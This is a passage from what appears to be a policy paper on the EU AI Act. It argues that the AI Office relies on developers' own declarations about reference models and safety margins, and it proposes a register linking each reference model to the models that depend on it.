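One mistaken assessment can affect every model that relies on it, and the shortcut removes the outside evaluators who might catch the mistake. Uuk describes an open letter warning that the EU's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and calling for the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly argues that the office enforces rules that depend on definitions it has little power over, and proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims. For Appendix 2, the important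 choices would be the reference model, the width of the safety margin and which gains in ability the developer dismissed as minor.

The AI Office can already demand documents from developers, so it could keep a register of every reference model and the models that depend on it. Without this register, the office may learn that a reference model is unsafe but not know which other models need a new one within six months.
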